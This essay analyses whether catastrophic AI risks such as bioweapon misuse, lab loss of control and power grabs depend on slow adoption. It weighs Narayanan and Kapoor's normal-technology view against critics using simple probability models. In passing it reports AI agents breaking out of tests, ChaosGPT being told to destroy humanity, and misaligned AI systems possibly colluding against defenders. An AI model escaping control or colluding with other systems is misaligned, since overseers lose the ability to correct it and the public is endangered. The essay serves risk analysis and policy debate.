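# Catastrophic AI risks that do not depend on broad adoption

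## What the normal-technology view says about the speed of AI

The normal-technology view holds that artificial intelligence (AI) is a powerful general-purpose technology that people can keep under control, and that its effects will unfold over decades. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They wrote against the view that AI will soon become superintelligent, far exceeding human abilities and perhaps escaping human control. The best-known version of that view, the scenario *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, had coincidentally come out two weeks earlier.

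Many readers have misunderstood the word "normal." Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they conceded that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) lists harms that are consistent with their reading of history: railways and oil produced monopolies, the combustion engine cost farm workers their jobs, and American meatpacking and coal mining were dangerous for years before they were adequately regulated. The normal-technology view is therefore compatible with a great deal of harm, but it implies that a sudden transformation within a year or two is at least very unlikely.

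### Four stages, each with its own speed

Narayanan and Kapoor get to "decades" by separating four things that people often lump together as AI progress:

- **Methods**: new techniques that make AI more capable, such as large language models, the text-producing programs behind ChatGPT. They also call this stage invention.
- **Applications**: products that consumers and businesses can use, which they also call innovation.
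- **Adoption**: the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology.
- **Diffusion**: the wider social process by which adoption spreads, and in which firms, norms and laws may have to change.

A reviewer for the legal-scholarship site Jotwell gives an example from law. Training the next version of a language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on top of it is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

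AI methods can improve very quickly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours of playing against itself to learn chess better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but it took more than two decades. Better software allowed driving in harder conditions, which produced better data for improving the software again. Unlike a lost game of chess, a crash may kill someone, so developers could widen the range of driving only a little in each round. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe factors that slow progress in methods, such as the cost of computing and AI researchers' habit of crowding around whatever idea is popular. But they say their argument would hold even if progress in methods sped up without limit.

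The second stage takes time because developers must turn a model that can do a task into a product that does it reliably. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but this is weak evidence of whether it can practise law, because the exam rewards recall and a lawyer's hardest work has no set answers to check against. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so developers have to learn it sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm for complex tasks.

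A company can release a free product worldwide in an afternoon, but users still need time to change how they work and to learn where the product fails. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide summarizes this as "deployment is not diffusion," meaning that the number of people who have access to a capability is a poor indicator of how many use it, for how long, and for what.

Their main historical case for the last stage is electricity. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric dynamos barely showed up in the productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners who electrified their plants gained little efficiency until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, which required new buildings, more autonomy for workers, and different hiring and training. Firms had to experiment to find these changes, because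 nobody could have worked them all out from the properties of the dynamo.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. They and their colleagues had earlier compiled about fifty cases where machine learning was used to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most used simple statistical models that are decades old, and none used the transformer, the design underlying today's language models. One reason is that it is hard to foresee how a complex model will fail. They give the example of a tool from Epic, an American maker of hospital record systems, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One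 of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had predicted sepsis partly from the treatment for it.

The sepsis tool is a slightly awkward example for the normal-technology view, because hospitals had already installed it widely when outside researchers measured how badly it performed. It is a strong reason for medicine to adopt AI slowly, but weaker evidence that medicine always does. The survey of fifty uses is better evidence of actual slowness, as are regulators that slow adoption, such as the US Food and Drug Administration for medical devices.

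Software engineering is the harder test, because adoption has been fastest there and the tools are the most advanced. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk for *Persuasion*, Narayanan said that AI already writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing, though perhaps more slowly than before. He argued that this is because writing code was only about a third of the job. People still have to decide what to build, check the result, fit it into a customer's systems and answer for it. Mounk objected that this might only reflect the present stage of the technology, and that companies built around AI from the start could hand AI much more of the deciding and checking. Narayanan called this a key disagreement with critics who accept his timescale but expect a larger transformation at the end of it.

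### Why deployment matters more than development

The four stages support a causal claim on which most of Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusions about risk depend. In their 2025 guide, they write, "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." Many steps separate a more capable model from any effect on society, and people can intervene at many points along the way, through product design, workplace rules, and law. They therefore think policymakers need to worry less about how fast capabilities grow and more about how people use them.

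They extend this to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design successively better AI systems. Many of the limits on what an AI system can do, such as access to data, money, equipment and legal permission, lie outside the system, and it can't remove them by improving its own design. (They allow in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves this.) For the same reason, they think a breakthrough in capabilities should not weaken anyone's belief in their view, and a disappointing model should not strengthen it. AI systems have broken test records month after month in 2026, but a new record doesn't affect the argument about diffusion. A critic has to show that the later stages have sped up, or that some effect does not depend on them.

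The word "deployed" is somewhat ambiguous, though. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in the same guide that a developer can now release a new capability to hundreds of millions of users almost at once. On their own account, then, deployment has become quick, and the slow part comes afterwards, while people and organisations learn how to use what they have. This slow learning holds back productivity gains, but it delays a harm only if the harm also depends on those later stages, so risks that arise at deployment can still arrive quickly.

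### Five kinds of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor sort the risks of AI into five kinds: accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment, and systemic harms that fall short of catastrophe.

"AI as Normal Technology" gives the main responsibility for preventing accidents to the companies that develop and deploy AI. It argues that market pressure will often be enough, because a product that keeps failing loses customers, and that safety regulation should cover the rest. It is also optimistic about engineering measures such as monitoring, automatic shut-offs, and limiting each system to the access it needs for its task. One exception it names is a company so large that its failure might also bring down civilisation, in which case market pressure would not be enough protection. The paper's example is a single AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions on its own) that controls almost every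 consumer device and destroys data on a vast scale.

"AI as Normal Technology" defines an arms race as competition in which companies or countries deploy ever more powerful AI with too little oversight, because the careful ones lose. The paper treats this as an old problem with known remedies. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Among makers of self-driving cars, caution has so far been an advantage: Waymo, which has a reputation for conservative deployment, leads the field, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. The paper acknowledges that regulation could fail if AI were adopted faster than regulators could respond. It reported no rapid adoption in highly consequential tasks as of 2025, and called the rate of adoption a key metric to track. This part of its argument explicitly depends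 on slow adoption.

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences against it to be outside the model, for example in email filters that catch fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. They expect AI to help defenders as well as attackers.

Misalignment means that an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user. Unlike misuse, it involves no wish to cause harm. It also differs from an accident, because the system works as designed or commanded, but the design or command failed to capture what people wanted. In a trivial case, a boat-racing program learned to circle one spot forever, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks. Part of their reasoning is again about adoption, since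 an organisation will try a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones, and a system that misreads its instructions will fail early.

Systemic harms include entrenched discrimination, mass job losses in particular occupations, inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power. According to the normal-technology view, these harms deserve far more attention than the catastrophic risks, because they come from people and organisations pursuing their ordinary interests with a more powerful tool.

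### What the forecast leaves out

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they take to be the median outcome, and they attach no probabilities to it because they think nobody has a sound basis for calculating them. Both limits matter a good deal for catastrophic risk, since a median forecast gives little information about rare events. AI could contribute to a disaster in year three even if it takes forty years to transform the economy, as they expect.

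"AI as Normal Technology" also excludes military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This limits the scope of some of the paper's comparisons. For example, it rejects the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons and prefers one with nuclear power, which never set off an arms race, but this argument is about accidents with civilian applications. The paper agrees that military AI is an area of concern.

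"Catastrophe" here means mass deaths or a lasting loss of control over a society, whether to an AI system or to a small group of people. This is narrower than much everyday use but slightly wider than Narayanan and Kapoor's definition. They class the concentration of power as a non-catastrophic harm, while an extreme and permanent case of it would count as a catastrophe here. A loss-of-control incident is smaller. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI describes loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to the *Hindustan Times* (2026) in *‘Significant loss of control’*. That can happen inside one company's computers for a weekend without anybody dying.

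Two more terms concern who can get hold of a capability. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Examples in November 2026 included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* listed among that month's new releases. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can run such a model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back.

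### Two arguments under one name

Many readers have accepted the normal-technology view on jobs but rejected it on danger. Thompson, for example, agreed that the labour market looked much as it would under a normal technology, but still thought that the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons might justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, replied that they had always made separate arguments about jobs and misuse. The first depends on the speed of diffusion, and the second on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability and how well a society can withstand and recover from attacks. They stated outright that attackers can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption.

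Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect slow adoption to stop a terrorist from misusing AI. But their answer on arms races depends on slow adoption, and their answer on misalignment partly does. They have since returned to safety in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), a response of more than 13,000 words to a summer in which AI agents broke out of their tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Which of their conclusions about risk depend on slow diffusion?

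## The objection that one system or one person can be enough

A critic can accept nearly everything that Narayanan and Kapoor write about slow adoption and still fear a catastrophe, because some catastrophes do not depend on broad adoption. While businesses are still reorganising themselves around AI, one person could use a model to help build a weapon that kills millions. One misaligned system could escape control inside the laboratory that trained it, or a small group could seize power with AI that nobody else has.

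The argument has three premises. The first is that one actor could cause mass harm by combining an AI capability with whatever else that actor can get. The second is that some actor with the capability will try to do this, or that an AI system will do it unasked. The third is that this can happen before most organisations have adopted AI. Evidence of slow diffusion doesn't weaken any of these premises. If anything, it supports the critics, because slower diffusion means the capability exists for longer before most institutions have adapted to it.

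In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of World Bank slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan sums up the world's preparedness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." A critic can accept his timescale and still doubt that the world is on track.

### Two models of risk

Many harms from technology are adoption-proportional, meaning that the expected harm grows with the amount of the technology in use:

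expected harm = deployments × failure rate × harm per failure

If 100,000 clinics use a diagnostic tool that fails seriously in one clinic in a thousand each year, and each failure injures two patients, the tool injures about 200 people a year. If half as many clinics use it, it injures about 100. Slow adoption also gives engineers time to learn from the first clinics before the tool reaches the rest, so the failure rate can fall as deployments rise. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of self-driving cars follows this pattern.

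A threshold-triggered risk is one that a single event can realise in full once the capability exists, however little AI is in general use. It needs a different formula:

probability of catastrophe in a year = 1 − (1 − q)^k

Here k is the number of people or systems able to trigger the catastrophe, and q is each one's chance of doing so within a year. Each has a 1 − q chance of not triggering it, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − q)^k, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

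The rates in this example are invented. Suppose that 1.2 billion people have access to a capable model, that 12 of them (one in a hundred million) want to cause mass harm, and that each of the 12 has a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance of a catastrophe that year is then 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%.

| Change to the example | k | q | Chance of catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
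| No change | 12 | 1% | 11.4% |
| Half of all businesses stop using AI | 12 | 1% | 11.4% |
| Nine users in ten lose access | 1.2 | 1% | 1.2% |
| Better defences cut each attacker's chance to a fifth | 12 | 0.2% | 2.4% |

Halving business adoption leaves all 12 would-be attackers with access, because they don't need an employer that has bought AI. Cutting access to a tenth leaves 1.2 of them on average, if attackers lose access at the same rate as everybody else. They might lose it more often if companies vet their customers well, or less often because they have more reason than most people to get around a ban. If somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model, all 12 can regain access.

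When the risk is small, the formula gives roughly k times q (here 12%, slightly above the true figure). A threshold-triggered risk is therefore also proportional to a quantity, and the two models differ mainly in which quantity that is. The usual measures of diffusion, firms and hours of work, could stay flat while millions more people gain access. The models also differ because the first event in a threshold-triggered risk is already the catastrophe. A yearly chance of 11.4% adds up to about 70% over ten years, and no smaller failures have to come first.

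The formula has a precedent in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017), which discusses why astronomers have found no other civilisations. The paper gives the chance that a civilisation survives for y years as (1 − P)^(Ey), where E is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending it, and P is the chance that each of them does so in a given year. The median survival time is then about 0.7 / (E × P), or just under six years with the invented figures above.

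Sotos, a physician, counts everyone who has the means in E and includes their motives in P, along with accidents and incompetence. This only divides the same risk differently. If k were all 1.2 billion users and q were one in ten billion, the chance would still be about 11%. He also lets E include machines that have the means themselves.

### Adoption, access and the single laboratory

Catastrophic risks from AI fall into three groups, depending on what makes them grow. Some grow with adoption. For example, a government can lose the ability to take back the decisions it hands to AI, but only if it has adopted AI widely. Others grow with access, meaning the number of people who can use a dangerous capability, whether through a free account or on their own computer. The rest grow with neither, because the system or the people responsible are inside one organisation and nobody else needs to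 have the technology.

Other researchers have drawn similar distinctions. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, cites earlier work that separates "decisive" existential risks from "accumulative" ones. Of the six catastrophic risks Chin examines, gradual loss of control fits the adoption group, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons fit the access group. Sudden loss of control can happen in a laboratory before any release. The expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes AI with dangerous capabilities as a low-probability, high-impact risk. It treats harm from AI's deep integration into institutions as a systemic problem beyond individual errors and misuse.

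Adoption and access are easy to confuse because both can grow at the same time. When a company releases a chatbot to the public, it gains hundreds of millions of users, perhaps including a few would-be attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor's slogan that "deployment is not diffusion" therefore supports the critics here, because the number of accounts is close to what matters for misuse, even if it is a poor measure of economic change.

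For a system inside one laboratory, k might be the number of developers training such systems. If five developers each had a 0.5% yearly chance of catastrophically losing control (again an invented rate), the total would be about 2.5% a year. Closing every public account would not change this figure. Restricting access could even make things worse if a small group holds AI nobody else has, since the group's power depends on other people not having it. So restricting access, which reduced misuse from 11% to 1.2% in the example, isn't a general remedy for threshold-triggered risks.

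### When defenders adopt slowly

Business adoption does make a difference to attackers when the businesses are also their targets. This is because q depends on defences, which have to spread through organisations at the usual slow pace.

Suppose that AI-assisted security would cut each attacker's yearly chance of success from 1% to 0.2% if every target adopted it. The chance of catastrophe would then fall from 11% to 2.4%, as in the table. If only half of the targets adopt it and attackers choose among them at random, the chance is about 7%. But attackers don't choose at random, and if they can always find an unprotected target that suits their purpose, the chance stays at 11%. In that case, slow diffusion leaves the risk higher than it could have been, because attackers get the capability on the day of release, while defenders are still arranging their budgets.

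*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes this argument about cybersecurity. Even if better defensive tools exist, too few organisations may adopt them in time, since many struggle with even basic security. An attacker, meanwhile, needs to find only one weakness. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, agree that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk.

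Defending against biological attacks may be harder still. Sotos points out that unless people can be vaccinated in advance, defenders have to detect an attack, identify the agent, develop and test a remedy, manufacture perhaps billions of doses, and distribute and administer them before the disease takes hold. Nearly all of these steps depend on institutions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage, though it also lists many open questions about how to shift the balance towards safety.

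Attackers can also be slow to adopt AI. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) considers the view that criminals will hesitate to rely on AI agents because attacks require stealth and discipline, and the agents are costly and prone to failure. The paper responds that phishing kits were also unreliable at first but were still profitable at scale, and predicts that any reluctance will fade as AI gets cheaper. This is a good answer for fraud, where a criminal can fail repeatedly and try again, but a weaker one for an attack that takes a year to prepare and may bring the police after a single mistake.

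AI can increase the number of attempts, even if each one remains as unlikely to succeed as before. After two compromises of widely used software packages, Zvi Mowshowitz observed in his newsletter *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* that defence still beats offence in most cases, but that offence is getting many more "shots on goal." In the invented example, doubling the number of attackers from 12 to 24 raises the yearly chance from 11% to 21%, even if their skill stays the same.

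### The few adopters who matter most

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, accepts that some laggards will resist AI for as long as they can, but doesn't think they matter much. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and his colleagues, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace.

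Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project are unimpressed by the survey of fifty prediction tools, because a hospital has to buy a sepsis predictor, connect it to its records and train the staff, while a doctor can just open ChatGPT. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions having decided to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that 40% of American adults used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Alexander and his colleagues reply that hours are a poor measure of importance. Their example is the American tariffs of April 2025. Several news outlets suggested that officials had used AI to work them out, which the government denied. If officials did use AI, a single session would have been enough.

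In *AI 2027*, the most important adopters are the AI laboratories, the government (especially politicians and their staff), and the military. Alexander and his colleagues base most of their case on these three, without ruling out other users. The laboratories face little regulation and know better than anyone how to use their own models. If AI speeds up their research, they will have better AI for the next round. Politicians who rely on AI could then loosen the rules that slow everyone else down. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, which the AI Futures Project takes as a sign that the department plans "to use AI for something."

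This is still an argument about adoption, but adoption by so few organisations that it would barely show up in a national survey of businesses. The AI Futures Project also objects that "AI as Normal Technology" excludes military AI. The project points out that the American military depends on civilian companies for its most advanced AI, so military competition can discourage a government from regulating those companies even if nobody connects a model to a weapon.

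The most important part of the argument is about laboratories, but fast adoption there leads to catastrophe only if the research it speeds up produces systems that can overcome obstacles outside. Alexander and his colleagues expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and they call this their biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. Readers who doubt this will happen should find the three-adopter argument less alarming. The evidence on government is also thin. One survey found that 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, but frequent use doesn't give AI much power if employees are only drafting emails with it.

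The AI Futures Project's other objection concerns the offence-defence balance. Kapoor and Narayanan hope to manage misuse by making sure defenders have AI as well. The AI Futures Project argues that if the defenders' AI is also misaligned, there may be no defence, because the two sides' systems could make a deal with each other. It adds in a footnote that defence might be possible if only some of the systems are misaligned. In terms of the formula, systems trained in similar ways may not be k independent dangers, because they may share a flaw and fail together, or all turn out to be fine.

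### Accepting the economics but not the reassurance

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay that also appeared on the forum LessWrong, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether AI will make the labour market unrecognisable by 2035. The essay's complaint is that this is the wrong thing to ask. Slow adoption by institutions is a fact about the institutions, and a technology can change the world gradually and still be unlike anything before it.

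The essay considers biological weapons the most concrete catastrophic danger, because AI would only have to lower the skill a person needs, not act on its own. It also disputes the idea that businesses will reject badly controlled AI because it makes too many mistakes. A system could be reliable nearly all the time, enough to sell, and still cause a disaster once. This is a fair criticism of relying on market pressure, since customers mostly punish frequent failures.

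Other parts of the essay are less convincing. It argues that a catastrophe deserves priority even at a low probability because the harm would be so great, but that argument doesn't help anyone choose between two policies unless they can estimate how much each reduces the probability. It also says that "AI as Normal Technology" does nothing to address a world in which motivated people can cause catastrophic harm, although Narayanan and Kapoor discuss misuse and propose defences against it. The essay accepts that their policy conclusions may be right, though for different reasons.

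One of its examples illustrates the two numbers in the formula. In 2023 an anonymous developer built ChaosGPT, an AI agent instructed to destroy humanity, and it posted some hostile messages on Twitter. So somebody was already willing to give an AI such a goal, if only as a stunt. The experiment was harmless because the agent had practically no chance of succeeding. The essay raises the possibility of someone repeating the stunt with the AI of 2030.

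Thompson is the most sympathetic of these critics. He calls the normal-technology essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing he has seen about AI, and offers evidence for it, before asking, "But what if it's wrong?" Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, he notes, American economic growth was average, unemployment was under 5%, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable.

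Thompson's worry begins with AI that can improve itself. Cars changed the world too, he writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." He cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, that there is a 60% chance AI will be able to improve itself by 2028. The first country with such AI might gain a lasting advantage in global power.

The comparison identifies something unusual about general-purpose AI, even though AI models don't turn themselves into coronaviruses and someone would still have to make one. A carmaker who improves an engine knows roughly what the new car will do, but AI developers can train a more capable model and only afterwards discover what dangerous things it has learned. Kapoor and Narayanan report that this is central to Thompson's case for extraordinary regulation, including rules that stop companies from selling products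 the government considers too dangerous. Three weeks before his essay, Thompson had written about Anthropic's decision not to release its Claude Mythos model to the general public because of its skill at hacking. Businesses outside Anthropic didn't have to build their work around Mythos for that skill to become a concern.

Kapoor and Narayanan complain that Thompson never specifies which restrictions he wants, which limits what his argument can establish. He gives good reasons not to feel reassured about safety by ordinary unemployment figures. But those figures also have no bearing on whether governments should ban particular models, which depends on how much a ban would reduce access, for how long, and with what downsides.

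### The vulnerable world

The general objection predates the debate about normal technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that nobody has drawn one so far to luck.

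In Bostrom's main thought experiment, physicists in the 1930s find that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Real atomic bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. The simpler method would eventually become known, because other scientists would discover it too, and governments couldn't confiscate all the world's glass, metal and batteries. Most people would never build such a bomb, but some would, out of hatred, for extortion or out of curiosity. Bostrom calls people who are willing to destroy civilisation, even if they would suffer greatly themselves, the "apocalyptic residual."

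Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition." In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts, no dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade, which excludes many events that would count as catastrophes in this report.

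In Bostrom's account, the more destructive an attack is, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could in a year make a disease that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. One person can therefore be enough even when an attack is moderately difficult, as long as a single success does sufficient damage and enough groups are trying.

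He also describes vulnerabilities that don't involve a few malicious people. Global warming builds up from the ordinary choices of millions, like a risk that grows in proportion to adoption. A dangerous experiment, by contrast, can cause harm without any adoption. In 1954 expert American scientists calculated that a hydrogen bomb test at a secure site would release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing.

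Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the world is vulnerable, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it isn't. He argues that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance, in some cases including constant surveillance of everyone. Finding this intolerable is a reason to look for narrower defences, but it isn't evidence that the danger is unreal.

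In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, the physicist Nielsen (2024) applies a similar idea to AI. He asks whether anyone will ever discover a "recipe for ruin," meaning a simple, inexpensive procedure that would let a person or small group of ordinary education and resources do catastrophic damage to humanity. He thinks superintelligent AI would hasten the discovery. He also thinks it matters little whether such a system obeys a human or acts for itself, because the basic problem is how much power it confers. A perfectly obedient system would be extremely dangerous in the hands of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that in the 1980s and 1990s sought weapons to kill nearly everyone.

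### What the objection leaves unproven

Nobody knows k or q. In the later paper *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), Sotos tried some values for biotechnology. About 180,000 people had published five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilisation, the median time until that happened would be 3.8 years. But an attacker may also need money, staff and equipment. With 2,755 capable actors and the same one-in-a-million chance, the median rises to 251 years. The two results differ only in how many actors are counted as capable, and the one-in-a-million figure is also an assumption. The formula can show which changes would reduce a risk, but not how large the risk is.

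The possibility that q is zero lowers the risk over many years much more than the risk in a single year. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI gives attackers no workable route to mass harm, and a 50% chance that each of the 12 attackers has a 2% yearly chance of success. The average chance per attacker is still 1% a year, and the risk for one year falls only from 11.4% to 10.8%. Over ten years, however, the risk falls from 70% to 46%, because there is a 50% chance that no number of attempts would succeed.

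The simple formula also treats each attempt as independent and leaves out what people learn from failures. Twelve attackers who need the same restricted material may all fail for the same reason. If the police stopped one of them halfway, governments would probably tighten security against the others. Some of the learning that makes risks manageable when they grow in proportion to adoption could also apply here, provided that the first serious attempt fails.

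There is also little historical evidence that small groups are becoming more destructive. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom on his own blog, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that many people in technology claim guns, bombs, poisons, germs and hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but that he had yet to see anyone show a data series with such a trend. He also warned that basing policy on very unlikely, extreme scenarios may go badly, just as extreme cases lead to bad law. However, the lack of a trend is weaker evidence against a sudden jump in destructive power, because a new capability could appear without years of gradually worsening attacks beforehand.

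Most importantly, one person or AI system still needs a way to cause mass harm. Sotos counts only actors with the "full stack," who can both obtain a weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. The basic designs of nuclear weapons are comparatively well known, yet he puts the number of people able to end civilisation with them at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. If an attack has five separate steps and an attacker has a 40% chance of completing each, the overall chance of success is about 1%. An AI model that made one step certain would raise it to only about 2.6%, because the attacker would still have to complete the other four. A misaligned system inside a laboratory would also need some way to cause mass deaths from the company's computers.

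Nielsen says no recipe for ruin is known today. Whether a technology becomes one depends partly on what else exists at the time, such as immunity to a disease or a working missile shield. Governments can therefore reduce the danger from attackers by limiting who has access to dangerous AI, which lowers k, or by making attacks harder to complete, which lowers q. Narayanan and Kapoor put most of their hope in lowering q.

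## How normal-technology proponents answer deliberate misuse

Attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so Kapoor and Narayanan's answer to misuse doesn't depend on slow adoption. In their 2026 reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that society can make the attacks fail. In their view, a model usually can't tell whether a request will lead to harm, so the main defences have to be outside the model. They also argue that limiting who can use AI delays attackers by a few months at most and leaves society badly prepared when the limits fail.

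Normal-technology proponents contrast resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, with nonproliferation, policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Thompson lists contests between attackers and defenders, such as locks against lockpicks, among the normal features of technology. He notes that these contests have settled into a new equilibrium without destroying the world, but he doubts that AI will follow the pattern.

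### What a model can see

In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the problem with the example of a phishing attack on a large company. The attacker uses AI to read social media profiles, pick out employees who have revealed useful details, write each of them a convincing email, and break into the accounts of those who give away their passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these tasks is malicious in itself. That is doubtful for breaking into accounts, but clearly true of writing the email. The plan that connects the tasks is in the attacker's own code, so a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or for theft.

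Developers could give models more context, such as a user's search history, to help them judge the user's intent. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose this because it violates least privilege, the security rule that a system should have access only to what its task requires. A chatbot that held everyone's private data would also be a new target for thieves. They accept that training models to refuse harmful requests deters casual offenders, but doubt it will ever stop determined ones.

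The argument is stronger for emails than for some other requests. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily, so a developer that refuses all such requests inconveniences only a small number of scientists. The company that runs a model can also gather information the model lacks, by asking customers to prove who they are or by looking for patterns across requests that seem harmless individually. Anthropic went further in April 2026 by choosing which customers could use Claude Mythos. The phishing example is therefore a good reason to doubt refusals but hardly weakens the case for vetting customers. However, nobody can vet the users of an open-weight model once it has been released.

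### Defences that work with or without AI

Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences to be "downstream" of the model, at the points where an attacker has to get something or break into something. Defences against phishing include email filters, browser protections against malicious websites, operating systems that block unauthorised access, and staff training. Against biological and chemical weapons, they want better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and AI tools that identify the riskiest new compounds. They also want trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find the gaps before a terrorist does. These defences apply whether the attacker has a commercial model, an open-weight model, a stolen one or no AI at all.

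The 2025 essay concludes that bioterrorism isn't an AI risk "any more than it is an internet risk" because the same defences apply, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups attempt an attack in a decade and that screening and materials controls stop 95% of attempts, so one gets through on average. If AI doubles the number of groups to 40, two get through. If it also makes them more competent, so that the controls stop only 90%, four get through. The defences are the same in all three cases, but AI is responsible for three of the four attacks in the last one. Knowing that the same defences apply helps a government decide where to put them, but it also needs to know how strong they must be and whether to slow the growth in attempts.

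Narayanan and Kapoor had a narrower aim. They said the risk of bioweapons was real, but worried that governments would buy AI-specific protections while continuing to neglect pandemic prevention. They wrote that it would be good if fear of AI made governments fix old weaknesses. In their reply to Thompson, they also concede that AI may lower some information barriers for attackers.

### Bug-finding tools and the defender's advantage

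Their best evidence that defenders gain from powerful tools comes from software. A fuzzer is a program that feeds other software unusual inputs until something breaks. A symbolic execution engine works out which inputs would lead a program into an unsafe state. For years both have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them for free. Defenders still benefited greatly, partly because they have deeper access to the systems they are testing, and partly because the security industry funded much of the work. Google has since added language models to its fuzzers. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models should require extraordinary measures when society has already adapted to superhuman bug-finding without such measures.

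Normal-technology proponents acknowledge that earlier transitions caused harm. Internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Proponents think government help with security might have reduced the harm.

Fuzzers are an imperfect precedent, though, because language models speed up a step that fuzzers mostly left to people. A fuzzer finds a flaw, but until recently someone still had to turn it into an exploit, a working method of attack. According to Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* (2026), this could take an experienced professional weeks or months, which gave defenders some time to repair their software. AI models can now do it in hours.

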